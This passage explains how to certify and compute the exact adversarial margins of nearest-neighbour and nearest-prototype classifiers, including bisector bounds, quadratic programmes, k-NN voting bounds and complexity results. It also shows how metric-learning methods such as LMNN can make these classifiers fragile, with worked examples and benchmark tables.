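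On MNIST, an l2 half-gap must be divided by 28 to give an l-infinity radius. At an l-infinity radius of 0.1, Saralajew and colleagues could certify only 2.9% of test images for the GLVQ model that uses l2 distance, but Voráček and Hein found that the model's exact robust accuracy was 80.9%.

The factor √d is sometimes necessary. Suppose the input and its own class's prototype are both at the origin, and the only other prototype is at (1, 1, …, 1) in 784 dimensions. The half-gap is 14, and dividing by √784 = 28 gives a certificate of 0.5. This is the true l-infinity margin, because raising every coordinate by 0.5 produces a tie. If the other prototype is at (28, 0, …, 0) instead, the half-gap and the certificate are unchanged, but the true margin is 14, because a tie requires raising the first coordinate by 14.

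A learned Mahalanobis distance also has a finite c for l2 attacks, which is the largest factor by which its linear map stretches a vector. Some distances have no finite c, such as the distance that is 0 between identical inputs and 1 between different ones. It satisfies the triangle inequality, so the half-gap theorem applies and gives an input that coincides with a training example a certified radius of 1/2. But any change to the input has size 1 under this distance, so the certificate covers only the unchanged input.

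## Can the exact margin of a nearest-neighbour classifier be computed?

The exact margin of a 1-NN classifier with Euclidean distance can be computed in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. The same problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Computing the exact margin avoids the main weakness of the half-gap, which can be a tenth of the true margin or less. But the computation becomes impractical when several neighbours vote, and it is NP-hard for some combinations of the classifier's distance and the threat norm.

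A small example with the input at (0, 0) shows what each method gains. Two training examples of the input's class are at (−1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), and one example of another class is at (0, 3). The threat norm is l2 unless stated otherwise. The nearest examples of the same class and the other class are 1 and 3 away, so the half-gap, (3 − 1)/2, certifies a radius of 1.

### The distance to one bisector

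Let a be an example of the input's own class and b an example of another class. The points equally far from a and b form a hyperplane, called their bisector. To bring the input x at least as close to b as to a, an attacker needs a change δ with

‖x + δ − b‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖²

Expanding both sides produces the term ‖δ‖² on each. The two terms cancel, which leaves a condition that is linear in δ:

δ·(b − a) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / 2

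An attacker on a linear classifier with weights b − a faces the same kind of condition, so the formula for linear classifiers applies:

distance to the bisector = (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖*)

The distances in the numerator must be Euclidean, because otherwise ‖δ‖² would not cancel. The attacker can use any norm, and the denominator uses the dual of that norm. For (−1, 0) and (0, 3), the l2 distance is (9 − 1)/(2√10), or 1.265.

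This is never less than half the difference between the two distances. For l2 attacks, factoring the numerator gives

distance to the bisector = half the difference × (‖x − b‖ + ‖x − a‖) / ‖b − a‖

and by the triangle inequality the last factor is at least 1. It equals 1 only when the input lies on the straight line between a and b. In the example it is 4/√10, or 1.265. For the earlier input at (−1, 3), with prototypes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), it is 3.3, which raises the certificate from 0.30 to the true margin of 1.

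The other example of the input's class, (1.5, 1.5), also has a bisector with (0, 3), at a distance of 1.061. An attacker who wants b to be the nearest example must cross both bisectors, so the larger distance, 1.265, is a certificate. If there are several examples of other classes, the attacker can choose among them, and the certificate is the smallest of these values:

certificate = smallest over b of (largest over a of the distance to the bisector of a and b)

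Khan and colleagues write that the distance to the boundary of a nearest-prototype classifier has a closed form. With Euclidean distance, this is true if the input's class has a single prototype, because the input then has only one bisector to cross for each prototype of another class. If the input's class has more prototypes, the formula gives only a lower bound in general.

### Crossing every bisector at once

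In the example, the nearest point on the farther bisector is (0.4, 1.2). It is 1.84 from both (−1, 0) and (0, 3), but only 1.14 from (1.5, 1.5), so 1-NN still gives it the original label. To change the label, the attacker must reach a point that lies on or beyond both bisectors. The shortest such change solves this problem:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to δ·(b − a) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / 2 for every a in the input's class

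This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* computes the exact margin by solving one such programme for each example b of another class and taking the shortest solution. For l1 or l-infinity attacks, the programmes are linear.

The example has one programme, with the constraints δ₁ + 3δ₂ ≥ 4 and −δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 1.5. Its solution is (−0.125, 1.375), which has length 1.381 and lies where the two bisectors meet, 1.63 from each of the three training examples.

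| Method | Result | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Half-gap | 1.000 | The two nearest distances |
| Farthest single bisector | 1.265 | The positions of one example from each class |
| Quadratic programme | 1.381 | Every example of the input's class |
| Moving straight toward (0, 3) | 1.500 | An attack, so an upper bound |

The last row matters because the shortest change does not always point straight at an example of another class, contrary to what Sitawarin and Wagner had suggested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* shows this, and also shows that a straight-line attack can overstate the margin by any factor.

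The quadratic programmes rely on the shape of the regions that 1-NN creates. Each training example has a Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to it than to any other example. These cells are convex when the distance is Euclidean, and *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples (2018)* describes the decision boundary as a union of their faces. Constructing all the cells to measure the distance to each would take time of order n^(d/2) for n examples in d dimensions, or n^392 for MNIST. A quadratic programme avoids this because it needs only the inequalities that define a region, not a list of its corners.

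A ReLU network's decision boundary also consists of flat pieces, but the number of cases to check can double with each additional ReLU. 1-NN with n training examples has only n cells.

### From polynomial to practical

Computing the exact margin for one MNIST test image requires solving about 54,000 quadratic programmes, one for each training image of another class. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve a single programme on a dataset of 6,000 examples. At that speed, one test image would take more than 12 days.

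The algorithm in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* solves an average of only 2.53 programmes per image. It sorts the training points of other classes by distance from the image and solves the programme for the nearest one, which gives an attack of length r. For each later point b, it first computes the distances from the image to a few of b's bisectors. If any of these exceeds r, an attack that reaches b must be longer than the one already found, so the algorithm skips b's programme. If the example above also had a training point of another class at (4, 0), that point could not affect the margin, because its bisector with (−1, 0) is 1.5 away, which is more than 1.381. Without the sorting, the average rises to 25.5 programmes.

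The algorithm also shrinks each programme by dropping constraints that cannot affect its solution. Suppose the input's class had an example at (0, −20). The input would already be 8.5 inside b's side of the bisector between that example and b, which is at (0, 3). The shortest change for b is at most 3, the length of a move all the way to b, so it cannot cross the bisector and the constraint can be dropped.

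The solver works with the dual problem, which gives each example a of the input's class a weight λₐ ≥ 0. Write cₐ for the right-hand side of a's constraint and v for the sum of λₐ(b − a). If δ meets every constraint, then

Σ λₐcₐ ≤ δ·v ≤ ½‖δ‖² + ½‖v‖²

so ½‖δ‖² is at least Σ λₐcₐ − ½‖v‖², whatever the weights. The best weights make the two sides equal. In the example, the constants are 4 for (−1, 0) and 2.25 for (1.5, 1.5). A weight of 0.4 on (−1, 0) alone gives a bound of 0.8 on ½‖δ‖², or a radius of 1.265. The farthest-bisector certificate is thus the best one can do with a single nonzero weight. Weights of 0.3 on both examples, which are close to optimal, already certify 1.380.

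Someone who needs only a certificate can therefore stop early, as long as they have some weights for every b. Any δ that meets the constraints for one b is a successful attack. Only the bisectors that pass through the solution can have nonzero weights, so few weights are nonzero. On MNIST, an average of about 50 out of 7,600 were. The solver therefore starts with all weights at zero and changes one at a time, which made it more than 60 times faster than three general-purpose solvers on a tenth of the MNIST training set.

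The table gives mean l2 results for 100 correctly classified test images. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows items of clothing.

| Method | Type of result | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Time for the MNIST images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest bisector | Certificate | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 s |
| All necessary programmes | Exact margin | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 s |
| First ten programmes | Attack | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 s |
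| First programme | Attack | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 s |
| Gradient attack on a smoothed copy | Attack | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 s |
| Straight lines, best of ten | Attack | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 s |

The bisector certificate is within about 8% of the exact margin on both datasets. The straight-line attack overstates the margin by 18% on MNIST and takes longer than the exact method.

The same approach works for nearest-prototype classifiers. On the MNIST model with 4,000 prototypes that had a mean half-gap of 0.39 and a mean margin of 1.99, Voráček and Hein obtained a mean certificate of 1.86 from the bisectors. Accounting for the limits on pixel values raised this to 1.96. Computing the improved certificates took 33 seconds for all 10,000 test images, while computing the exact margins took about half a second per image.

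Voráček and Hein also give a quick test for whether the bisector certificate is exact. The test takes the nearest point on the decisive bisector and checks that no prototype of the input's class is closer to it than b. In the three-point example the test fails, because (1.5, 1.5) is closer to that point than b. The test succeeded for 33% of the correctly classified MNIST images and 73% of those in a CIFAR-10 model. The remaining MNIST images needed an average of 1.77 quadratic programmes each, out of a possible 3,600.

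Because the certificate takes little computation, Voráček and Hein could train prototypes to enlarge it directly. They capped the certificate that each training input could contribute, so that training would not give a few inputs large margins by reducing those of many others. The resulting classifier had an exact robust accuracy of 73.0% on MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58, compared with 67.1% for the GLVQ model.

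### Voting among k neighbours

With two classes and an odd k, the other class needs m = (k + 1)/2 votes to win. At least m of its examples must then be closer to the input than all but m − 1 examples of the input's own class. For each such example b, the attacker can leave at most m − 1 bisectors uncrossed, and so must move at least the m-th largest bisector distance. This has to hold for m different examples at once, which gives

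margin ≥ m-th smallest over b of (m-th largest over a of the distance to the bisector of a and b)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* derives this bound for Euclidean distance, and Wang and colleagues extended it to Mahalanobis distances. Computing the bound with N training examples takes time of order N² per test input, whatever the value of k. For an MNIST image, this means considering about 324 million pairs of training examples.

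Suppose the running example has another training point of the other class at (0, 4), and the classifier uses three neighbours, so m = 2. The bisector distances are 1.265 and 1.061 for (0, 3), and 1.972 and 1.819 for (0, 4). The second-largest distances for the two points are 1.061 and 1.819 respectively, and the second-smallest of these, 1.819, is the exact margin. Half the difference between the second-nearest distances certifies a margin of only 0.94.

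The bound can also be far too small, because it checks each b separately. Suppose the input and three examples of its class are all at 0 on a line, and the other class has two examples, at −3 and 3. The bisectors between 0 and these two examples are 1.5 from the input, so the bound for 3-NN is 1.5. But the label changes only if both examples are among the three nearest, and no point is closer to both −3 and 3 than to 0. The label therefore never changes, and the true margin is infinite.

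The gap between the certified margin and the change an attack needs widens as k grows. On a two-class version of MNIST containing only 0s and 8s, *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* reports that the mean certificate fell from 2.27 at k = 1 to 2.18 at k = 9, while the change an attack needed grew from 2.49 to 3.79.

Wang and colleagues measured both bounds for k = 11 on MNIST with all ten digits, using a Mahalanobis distance they had trained for robustness. They computed the certified errors on 1,000 randomly chosen test images. The table compares the results with the exact error of 1-NN under the same training method.

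| l2 radius | 1-NN, exact robust error | k = 11, certified robust error | k = 11, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| 1.0 | 22.2% | 27.6% | 7.7% |
| 1.5 | 45.5% | 53.7% | 10.9% |
| 2.0 | 75.7% | 76.0% | 16.0% |

At radius 2, the true robust error for k = 11 could be anywhere from 16.0% to 76.0%. The certified error is almost the same as the exact error of 1-NN, so if voting makes the classifier more robust, the certificate does not show it. The attack may also miss many vulnerable images, because it is a general-purpose search that uses only the predicted labels. The two bounds differ slightly even at radius 0, because the certified one, like the earlier k-NN certificate, pools all the other classes.

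### Searching outward from the input

An exact method for k-NN must keep track of which k examples are nearest. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification (2019)* restates the classical result that the space can be divided into convex cells, one for each possible set of k nearest examples. With n training examples there are at most "n choose k" cells, each with at most k(n − k) constraints. The vote is constant within a cell, so one quadratic programme gives the distance to that cell.

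For any fixed k, there are at most n^k cells, so computing the exact margin still takes polynomial time. This is little help in practice, because 60,000 training examples can produce up to 36 trillion cells for k = 3 and about 10⁴⁵ for k = 11.

*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents GeoAdEx, an algorithm that avoids visiting most of these cells by searching outward from the input. Adapted from a method for verifying ReLU networks, it measures the distance from the input to each face of the current cell, crosses the nearest face that leads to an unvisited cell, and repeats. When the nearest remaining face leads to a cell with a different label, the distance to that face is the exact margin.

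In the running example with k = 1, the search starts in the cell of (−1, 0). The nearest face, at a distance of 0.60, leads to the cell of (1.5, 1.5), which has the same label. The next nearest face, at a distance of 1.381, leads to the cell of (0, 3), which has a different label, so the search ends. If the search had run out of time after crossing one face, it would still have certified a radius of 0.60.

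The sets of k nearest examples for neighbouring cells differ by exactly one example, which limits the faces the algorithm must check. Even so, the exact search is too slow for large datasets. The practical version considers only replacements close to the current k examples. It can miss cells, so its results are only upper bounds on the margin.

Sitawarin and colleagues compared this version with three earlier attacks on seven datasets. It found the smallest average changes on all seven for k = 3 and k = 5, and on four for k = 7. The average improvement over the best earlier attack was 11% for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7, and the largest was 25%. GeoAdEx sometimes took ten times as long. The earlier attacks had therefore overstated the margins of k-NN, but these results don't show by how much, because GeoAdEx may overstate them too.

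### Checking a whole region

Another approach is to fix a radius and determine which labels the classifier could give anywhere within it. *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Fassina, Ranzato and Zanella, 2024) does this with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs an algorithm on sets of values instead of single values. The technique makes each set large enough to include every possible result. Its k-NN certifier represents these sets as intervals or as zonotopes, which also record how different quantities depend on the same inputs.

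Comparing intervals of distances can certify a radius much smaller than the exact margin. Suppose an l-infinity attacker can change each coordinate of the running example by up to 1. The distance to (−1, 0) can then be as large as 2.24, and the distance to (0, 3) as small as 2. These intervals overlap, so comparing them can't rule out a change of label. But the two extremes occur at different points, so the attacker can't reach both at once. The exact l-infinity margin is 1.375, while the intervals certify a radius of only 0.90.

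Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, present a certifier that is sound, meaning it never certifies a fragile input, and complete, meaning it certifies every robust one. It divides the space into hypercubes and finds every label the attacker can obtain, using a graph of which training examples can be closer to the perturbed input than others. Shakeel (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, reports that the certifier verified more than 90% of samples, a figure that depends on the radius. Because the certifier gives a definite answer at each radius, running it at different radii can locate the margin to any desired precision, though completeness does not guarantee that each run is fast.

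### Other distances and threat norms

The quadratic programmes require flat bisectors, but bisectors under l1 and l-infinity distances generally aren't flat. Voráček and Hein worked out how hard it is to compute the exact margin of a nearest-prototype classifier for each combination of distance and threat norm, for inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

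| Classifier's distance | l1 attacker | l2 attacker | l-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| l2 | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| l-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When the classifier uses l1 distance, computing the exact margin can be hard even with only two prototypes. Suppose that in one coordinate the input is at 0, its own prototype at 4 and the other prototype at 5. Moving the input from 0 to 4 brings it closer to both prototypes equally. Only the last step, from 4 to 5, brings it closer to the other prototype and further from its own. An l1 or l2 attack limits the total change across all coordinates, so the attacker must choose which coordinates to move the whole way. This is the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, and it is NP-hard.

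An l-infinity attacker can change each coordinate up to a limit without trading one off against another. Its best move is to shift every coordinate as far as the limit allows toward a prototype of another class, without passing it. The same move is best against every prototype of the input's class, so comparing prototypes in pairs gives the exact margin.

With l-infinity distance, a single pair of prototypes is easy for all three attackers. The difficulty comes from having many prototypes in the input's class. Since l-infinity distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the attacker can get far from a prototype by changing just one coordinate. But a value of that coordinate that works against one prototype may fail against another. Voráček and Hein use such conflicts to encode 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about satisfying many logical conditions together. Their construction places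 some prototypes outside the range of valid inputs, which is possible for learned prototypes but not for stored images, so the proof doesn't directly cover 1-NN on images.

Pairs of prototypes still give a certificate when the exact margin is hard to compute. For an MNIST classifier with l-infinity distance and an l-infinity attacker, the mean certificate rose only slightly, from 0.3545 with the half-gap to 0.3616 with pairs.

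A learned Mahalanobis distance is Euclidean distance after a linear map, so its bisectors are flat in input space, as they are for l2 distance. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of quadratic programmes to compute exact l2 margins for 1-NN with learned metrics.

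## Does margin training carry over to a learned metric?

Training to enlarge adversarial margins carries over to Mahalanobis metric learning, where the calculations are simpler than for deep networks. But the classical "large-margin" method for learning a metric enlarges a gap between distances rather than the adversarial margin, which can make 1-NN much easier to attack. On MNIST, 1-NN with plain Euclidean distance withstands attacks far better than 1-NN with most learned metrics.

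### The gap that LMNN enforces

Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul (2005) introduced large-margin nearest neighbour classification (LMNN), and Weinberger and Saul (2009) described it more fully under the same title, *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*. LMNN first assigns each training input a few "target neighbours", normally the three nearest examples of the same class in Euclidean distance. It then fits a matrix M to keep these neighbours close to the input and examples of other classes further away.

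Write D(x, z) for the squared Mahalanobis distance (x − z)ᵀM(x − z). For a triplet made up of an input x, a target neighbour x⁺ and an example x⁻ of another class, LMNN asks for

D(x, x⁻) − D(x, x⁺) ≥ 1

The loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

- The pull term adds up D(x, x⁺) over all inputs and their target neighbours.
- The push term adds up max(0, 1 + D(x, x⁺) − D(x, x⁻)) over all triplets, so it is zero once every triplet has a gap of at least 1.

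Both terms are convex in M. Weinberger and Saul present LMNN as the nearest-neighbour counterpart of the support vector machine, which uses the same hinge loss. They straightened the MNIST digits and reduced each image to 164 numbers, and LMNN then cut the test error from 2.43% to 1.72%. They also expected the gap to make the classifier robust to small amounts of noise.

However, a gap of 1 is not a distance in input space. Weinberger and Saul note that the 1 is arbitrary, because asking for a gap of c would simply multiply the best M by c. How far an attacker must move the input depends on how fast the gap shrinks as the input moves.

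### From the gap to an adversarial margin

To bring x at least as close to x⁻ as to x⁺, an attacker needs a change δ with D(x + δ, x⁻) ≤ D(x + δ, x⁺). As with Euclidean distance, the terms quadratic in δ cancel, which leaves

δ·M(x⁻ − x⁺) ≥ (D(x, x⁻) − D(x, x⁺)) / 2

The attacker therefore faces a linear classifier with weights M(x⁻ − x⁺), and the shortest change in l2 has length

triplet margin = (D(x, x⁻) − D(x, x⁺)) / (2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖₂)

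Wang and colleagues derive this formula, as do Yang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning*.

The numerator is the gap that LMNN enforces, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a change to x can reduce that gap. Take x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (0.3, 0) and x⁻ = (0.4, 3), first with Euclidean distance (M is the identity) and then with M = diag(100, 1), which stretches the first coordinate tenfold.

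| M | D(x, x⁺) | D(x, x⁻) | Gap | ‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖₂ | Adversarial margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.09 | 9.16 | 9.07 | 3.00 | 1.51 |
| diag(100, 1) | 9 | 25 | 16 | 10.44 | 0.77 |

Stretching the first coordinate widens the gap by three-quarters but halves the margin. With Euclidean distance, a change of 1 in the first coordinate reduces the gap by only 0.2. After the stretch, the same change reduces it by 20. The smallest successful attack changes from (0.05, 1.51), which is almost entirely in the second coordinate, to (0.73, 0.22).

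Multiplying M by a constant does not change the margin, because the numerator and the denominator scale by the same factor. The margin therefore depends only on how much M stretches some directions relative to others.

### How LMNN can prefer a fragile metric

LMNN would not learn diag(100, 1) from this triplet, because the pull term would rise from 0.09 to 9. But the pull term is not always smaller for the metric with the larger margin. A support vector machine maximises a distance because it penalises the slope of its score. In LMNN, the slope of the gap is 2‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖₂, and neither term of the loss penalises it. The pull term only penalises stretching along directions where target neighbours differ.

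Suppose x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (0, 1) and x⁻ = (0.5, 2). Euclidean distance gives a gap of 3.25 and an adversarial margin of 1.45, but the pull term is 1. The matrix diag(4, 0) ignores the second coordinate, which reduces the pull term to 0 and leaves a gap of 1. LMNN's loss is then zero, the lowest it can be, but the margin falls to 0.25 because the classifier uses only the first coordinate, where the two classes are 0.5 apart. Every other matrix that brings the loss to zero gives the same margin.

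Yang and colleagues simulated a case in which the damage is larger. Each input has three features, and the third is the sum of the first two plus a tiny amount of noise. LMNN classified 95.5% of the test inputs correctly, but its average triplet margin was 0.05, compared with 0.83 for Euclidean distance. The matrix that LMNN learned multiplies squared distances along the direction (1, 1, −1) by about 61, while the multipliers for the two directions perpendicular to it add up to only about 3. The simulated inputs hardly differ along (1, 1, −1), because x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is nearly zero for all of them, so stretching that direction barely affects LMNN's loss. An attacker can exploit the stretch because a perturbed input doesn't have to keep x₁ + x₂ − x₃ near zero.

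Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), another classical method, has a similar weakness. It models each training input as drawing a random neighbour, with probability proportional to exp(−D), and maximises the expected share of neighbours with the right label. An input x is exp(D(x, x⁻) − D(x, x⁺)) times as likely to draw x⁺ as x⁻, so NCA also rewards a wide gap between the two distances, no matter how small a perturbation an attacker needs to close it.

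### Classical metrics under exact verification

Wang and colleagues measured how much these methods reduce robustness. They learned metrics on six datasets and computed the exact l2 margins of the resulting 1-NN classifiers. The table gives errors on 1,000 test inputs for three of the datasets. Splice contains DNA sequences in two classes, and Pendigits contains digits written with a pen on a tablet. ITML is designed to learn a metric that satisfies constraints on pairs of examples while staying close to a starting metric. LFDA adapts a classical method for separating classes, and ARML is the robust method that Wang and colleagues propose.

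| Metric | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, radius 1 | Splice, no attack | Splice, radius 0.2 | Pendigits, no attack | Pendigits, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 27.4% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 3.2% | 34.7% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 45.2% | 13.0% | 40.4% | 3.4% | 58.6% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 99.9% | 19.0% | 53.3% | 2.9% | 57.0% |
| ITML | 7.3% | 92.8% | 30.6% | 67.9% | 4.9% | 79.4% |
| LFDA | 15.2% | 100.0% | 26.4% | 60.5% | 4.2% | 60.3% |
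| ARML | 2.4% | 22.2% | 13.0% | 37.0% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

On MNIST, LMNN is about as accurate as Euclidean distance without an attack, but perturbations of l2 norm at most 1 can make it misclassify practically every image. NCA makes fewer errors than Euclidean distance on clean images but many more under attack. The order is similar when 11 neighbours vote. In that setting, the error rates under a general-purpose attack of radius 1 are 10.4% for Euclidean distance, 12.0% for NCA, 33.6% for LMNN and 7.7% for ARML.

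A well-trained LMNN metric probably doesn't have to be as fragile as LMNN's 99.9% suggests. Wang and colleagues ran the classical methods with a software library's default settings, and LMNN was barely more accurate than Euclidean distance, whereas Weinberger and Saul had used it to cut the error by more than a quarter. Weinberger and Saul first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. This also limits the attacker, because moving an input in a discarded direction doesn't change the prediction.

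Yang and colleagues also used PCA, in an experiment with 2,000 MNIST training images. LMNN's average triplet margin was 0.153, 27% below the 0.209 for Euclidean distance but well above zero. On Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters, LMNN's average margin was slightly larger than Euclidean distance's (0.110 against 0.101).

Splice is the only one of the six datasets on which most of the learned metrics are more robust than Euclidean distance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the poor accuracy of Euclidean distance, which misclassifies 32% of the inputs before any attack. That explains only part of the difference, because the learned metrics are also more robust on the inputs that each classifier gets right. An attack of radius 0.2 changes the predictions for 53% of those inputs with Euclidean distance, 42% with LMNN, 31% with NCA and 28% with ARML. So the learned metrics also gave the correctly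 classified inputs larger margins.

A metric can do this by removing features unrelated to the class. Suppose x = (0, 0), x⁺ = (0, 2) and x⁻ = (2, 1), and the second coordinate is irrelevant. With Euclidean distance, the gap is 1 and the margin is 0.22. Setting M to diag(1, 0) removes the second coordinate, which widens the gap to 4 and raises the margin to 1. In the LMNN example above, the same kind of matrix eliminated most of the margin because the coordinate it removed separated the classes better than the one it kept.

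### The perturbation loss

Since the triplet margin has a formula, one can train M to enlarge it directly. Yang and colleagues do this by adding a "perturbation loss" to LMNN. They take triplets from each training input's three target neighbours and its ten nearest examples of other classes, and choose a target margin τ. Each triplet then contributes

- max(0, τ² − margin²) if x is closer to x⁺ than to x⁻, and
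- τ² otherwise.

With τ = 1, the triplet from the first example has no penalty under Euclidean distance, where its margin is 1.51. Under diag(100, 1), its margin is 0.77 and its penalty is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. The total loss is LMNN's loss plus λ times the average penalty.

Training updates M by gradient descent. One part of the perturbation loss's gradient widens the gap, as LMNN does, and the other reduces ‖M(x⁺ − x⁻)‖₂, so that a change in the input closes the gap more slowly. A step can leave M with negative eigenvalues, which would make some squared distances negative, so the program sets those eigenvalues to zero after each step.

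The target τ stops training from pushing on inputs that are already far from the boundary. Yang and colleagues want training to concentrate on the inputs nearest the boundary, but squaring the margin works against this. The gradient of margin² is proportional to the margin, so a triplet with a margin of 0.01 gets a push one-fiftieth as strong as an otherwise similar triplet with a margin of 0.5. A triplet on the wrong side gets no push from this term, because its penalty is constant. LMNN's own loss has to handle these cases, and it can because it pushes equally hard on every triplet with a gap below 1.

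The perturbation loss doesn't depend on the overall scale of M, so the LMNN terms must also set the scale. The combined loss is no longer convex, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach even a local optimum. In their tests, accuracy settled after about 500 steps.

In the simulated data with three features, the perturbation loss raised the average margin from LMNN's 0.05 to 0.70 and the accuracy from 95.5% to 96.0%. Euclidean distance still had the largest average margin, 0.83. It also had the largest in a simpler simulation with two features, where the average margins were 0.17 for Euclidean distance, 0.15 for LMNN and 0.16 with the perturbation loss.

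### Random noise is a weak test

On 13 small and medium-sized datasets, the perturbation loss changed LMNN's accuracy on unaltered inputs by an average of 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13, but by more than a point on only one. To test robustness, Yang and colleagues mainly added Gaussian noise to the test inputs. At the noise level they used for most comparisons, the perturbation loss improved LMNN on 12 datasets, with a median gain of 1.2 points. Euclidean distance, which needs no training, did better than LMNN with the perturbation loss on six of the 13.

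Gaussian noise is a weak test of worst-case robustness because it spreads over all directions, while an attacker moves the input straight toward the boundary. In d dimensions, noise of length r typically moves the input by only about r/√d in any given direction. The stronger noise in the MNIST experiment had an average length of 0.29, which Yang and colleagues describe as larger than the average margin. Even if all of it had fallen within the 141 dimensions that PCA kept, it would have moved an image toward a given boundary by only about 0.025, roughly a sixth of LMNN's average margin.

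*Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the work, tested robustness only with Gaussian noise. In an appendix to the journal version, Yang and colleagues also moved each test input by 0.2 in the direction given by the triplet formula. For the formula, they used the nearest example of the input's own class and the nearest of another class, as measured by the learned metric. The table shows the accuracy of 3-NN on two datasets, WDBC (measurements of breast tumours) and Sonar (echoes from metal and rock).

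| Data | Metric | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Directed change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDBC | Euclidean | 96.3% | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| WDBC | LMNN | 97.0% | 91.7% | 59.3% |
| WDBC | LMNN + perturbation loss | 97.1% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Sonar | Euclidean | 85.2% | 83.5% | 71.8% |
| Sonar | LMNN | 86.7% | 83.6% | 42.4% |
| Sonar | LMNN + perturbation loss | 87.8% | 85.0% | 56.0% |

On Sonar, LMNN looks as robust as Euclidean distance under Gaussian noise, but it is 29 points worse under directed changes. Adding the perturbation loss to LMNN recovered much of the lost robustness, especially on WDBC, and improved on plain LMNN on 12 of the 13 datasets. But Euclidean distance still did better than LMNN trained with this loss on 10 of them.

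These accuracies are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the attack is not worst-case. Its direction comes from a single triplet, although 3-NN uses a vote among three neighbours, and a different triplet might have given a stronger attack. The bound may also be looser for some metrics than for others. Yang and colleagues chose τ and the other settings for accuracy on unaltered data, so settings chosen for robustness might have done better.

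Simpler penalties worked about as well as the perturbation loss. One, which pulls M toward the identity matrix and so the metric toward Euclidean distance, did better than the perturbation loss under directed changes on seven of the 13 datasets. On Isolet, a penalty that favours low-rank matrices gave an average margin of 0.151, compared with 0.125 for the perturbation loss, with almost the same accuracy. Adding the perturbation loss to the low-rank penalty raised the margin only to 0.156.

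Limiting the spectral norm, as Lipschitz networks do, did not work as well. Penalizing the spectral norm of M raised LMNN's accuracy under directed changes from 59.3% to only 65.0% on WDBC and slightly lowered it on Sonar. Yang and colleagues had expected difficulty, because a metric must stretch some directions to give every triplet a gap of 1. The penalty limits the largest stretch in any direction, but the triplet margin depends only on how much M stretches the difference between x⁺ and x⁻.

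### One triplet's margin is not the classifier's margin

The triplet margin is the distance an input must move for x⁻ to become as close as x⁺. Yang and colleagues describe it as the largest change the input can tolerate without a change in its prediction. This is not generally true for a 1-NN classifier with more than one example per class, because the label may depend on some other example.

In the first example, with Euclidean distance, the triplet margin was 1.51. If the other class also has a training example at (0, −2), an attacker can move the input towards that point instead, and the classifier's margin falls to 0.97, the triplet margin for that point. If the input's own class then gains a training example at (0, −1), the input has to move further before it is closest to (0, −2), and the classifier's margin rises to 1.50. The original triplet's margin is 1.51 in all three cases.

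An attacker may find it easier to reach the boundary with a more distant example of another class than with the nearest one, because "nearest" refers to the learned metric while the attacker's budget is measured in the original input space. The average margin over triplets can also be large even when an attacker can easily exploit a few of them.

The bisector certificate for 1-NN takes every pair of examples into account. For a learned metric, the triplet margin replaces the Euclidean distance to the bisector:

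adversarial margin ≥ smallest over x⁻ of (largest over x⁺ of the triplet margin)

### ARML

Wang and colleagues use this certificate as the starting point for adversarially robust metric learning (ARML). Ideally, training would choose M to enlarge the certificate of every training input, after removing that input from the stored examples. But finding the right pair of examples for each input means comparing all pairs, and the answer changes whenever M does. ARML therefore samples the pairs:

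1. It starts with Euclidean distance and writes M as GᵀG, which guarantees that squared distances never become negative.
2. For each training input, it picks at random one of the ten nearest examples of the same class and one of the ten nearest examples of other classes, measured with the current M.
3. It computes the triplet margin, which is negative if the input is closer to the example of another class.
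4. It adjusts G to increase the average of these margins, and returns to step 2 with the new M.

Wang and colleagues repeat this for 1,000 passes through the data, with the same settings for all six datasets. The adjustment in step 4 treats the choice of neighbours as fixed, although changing M can change which examples are nearest.

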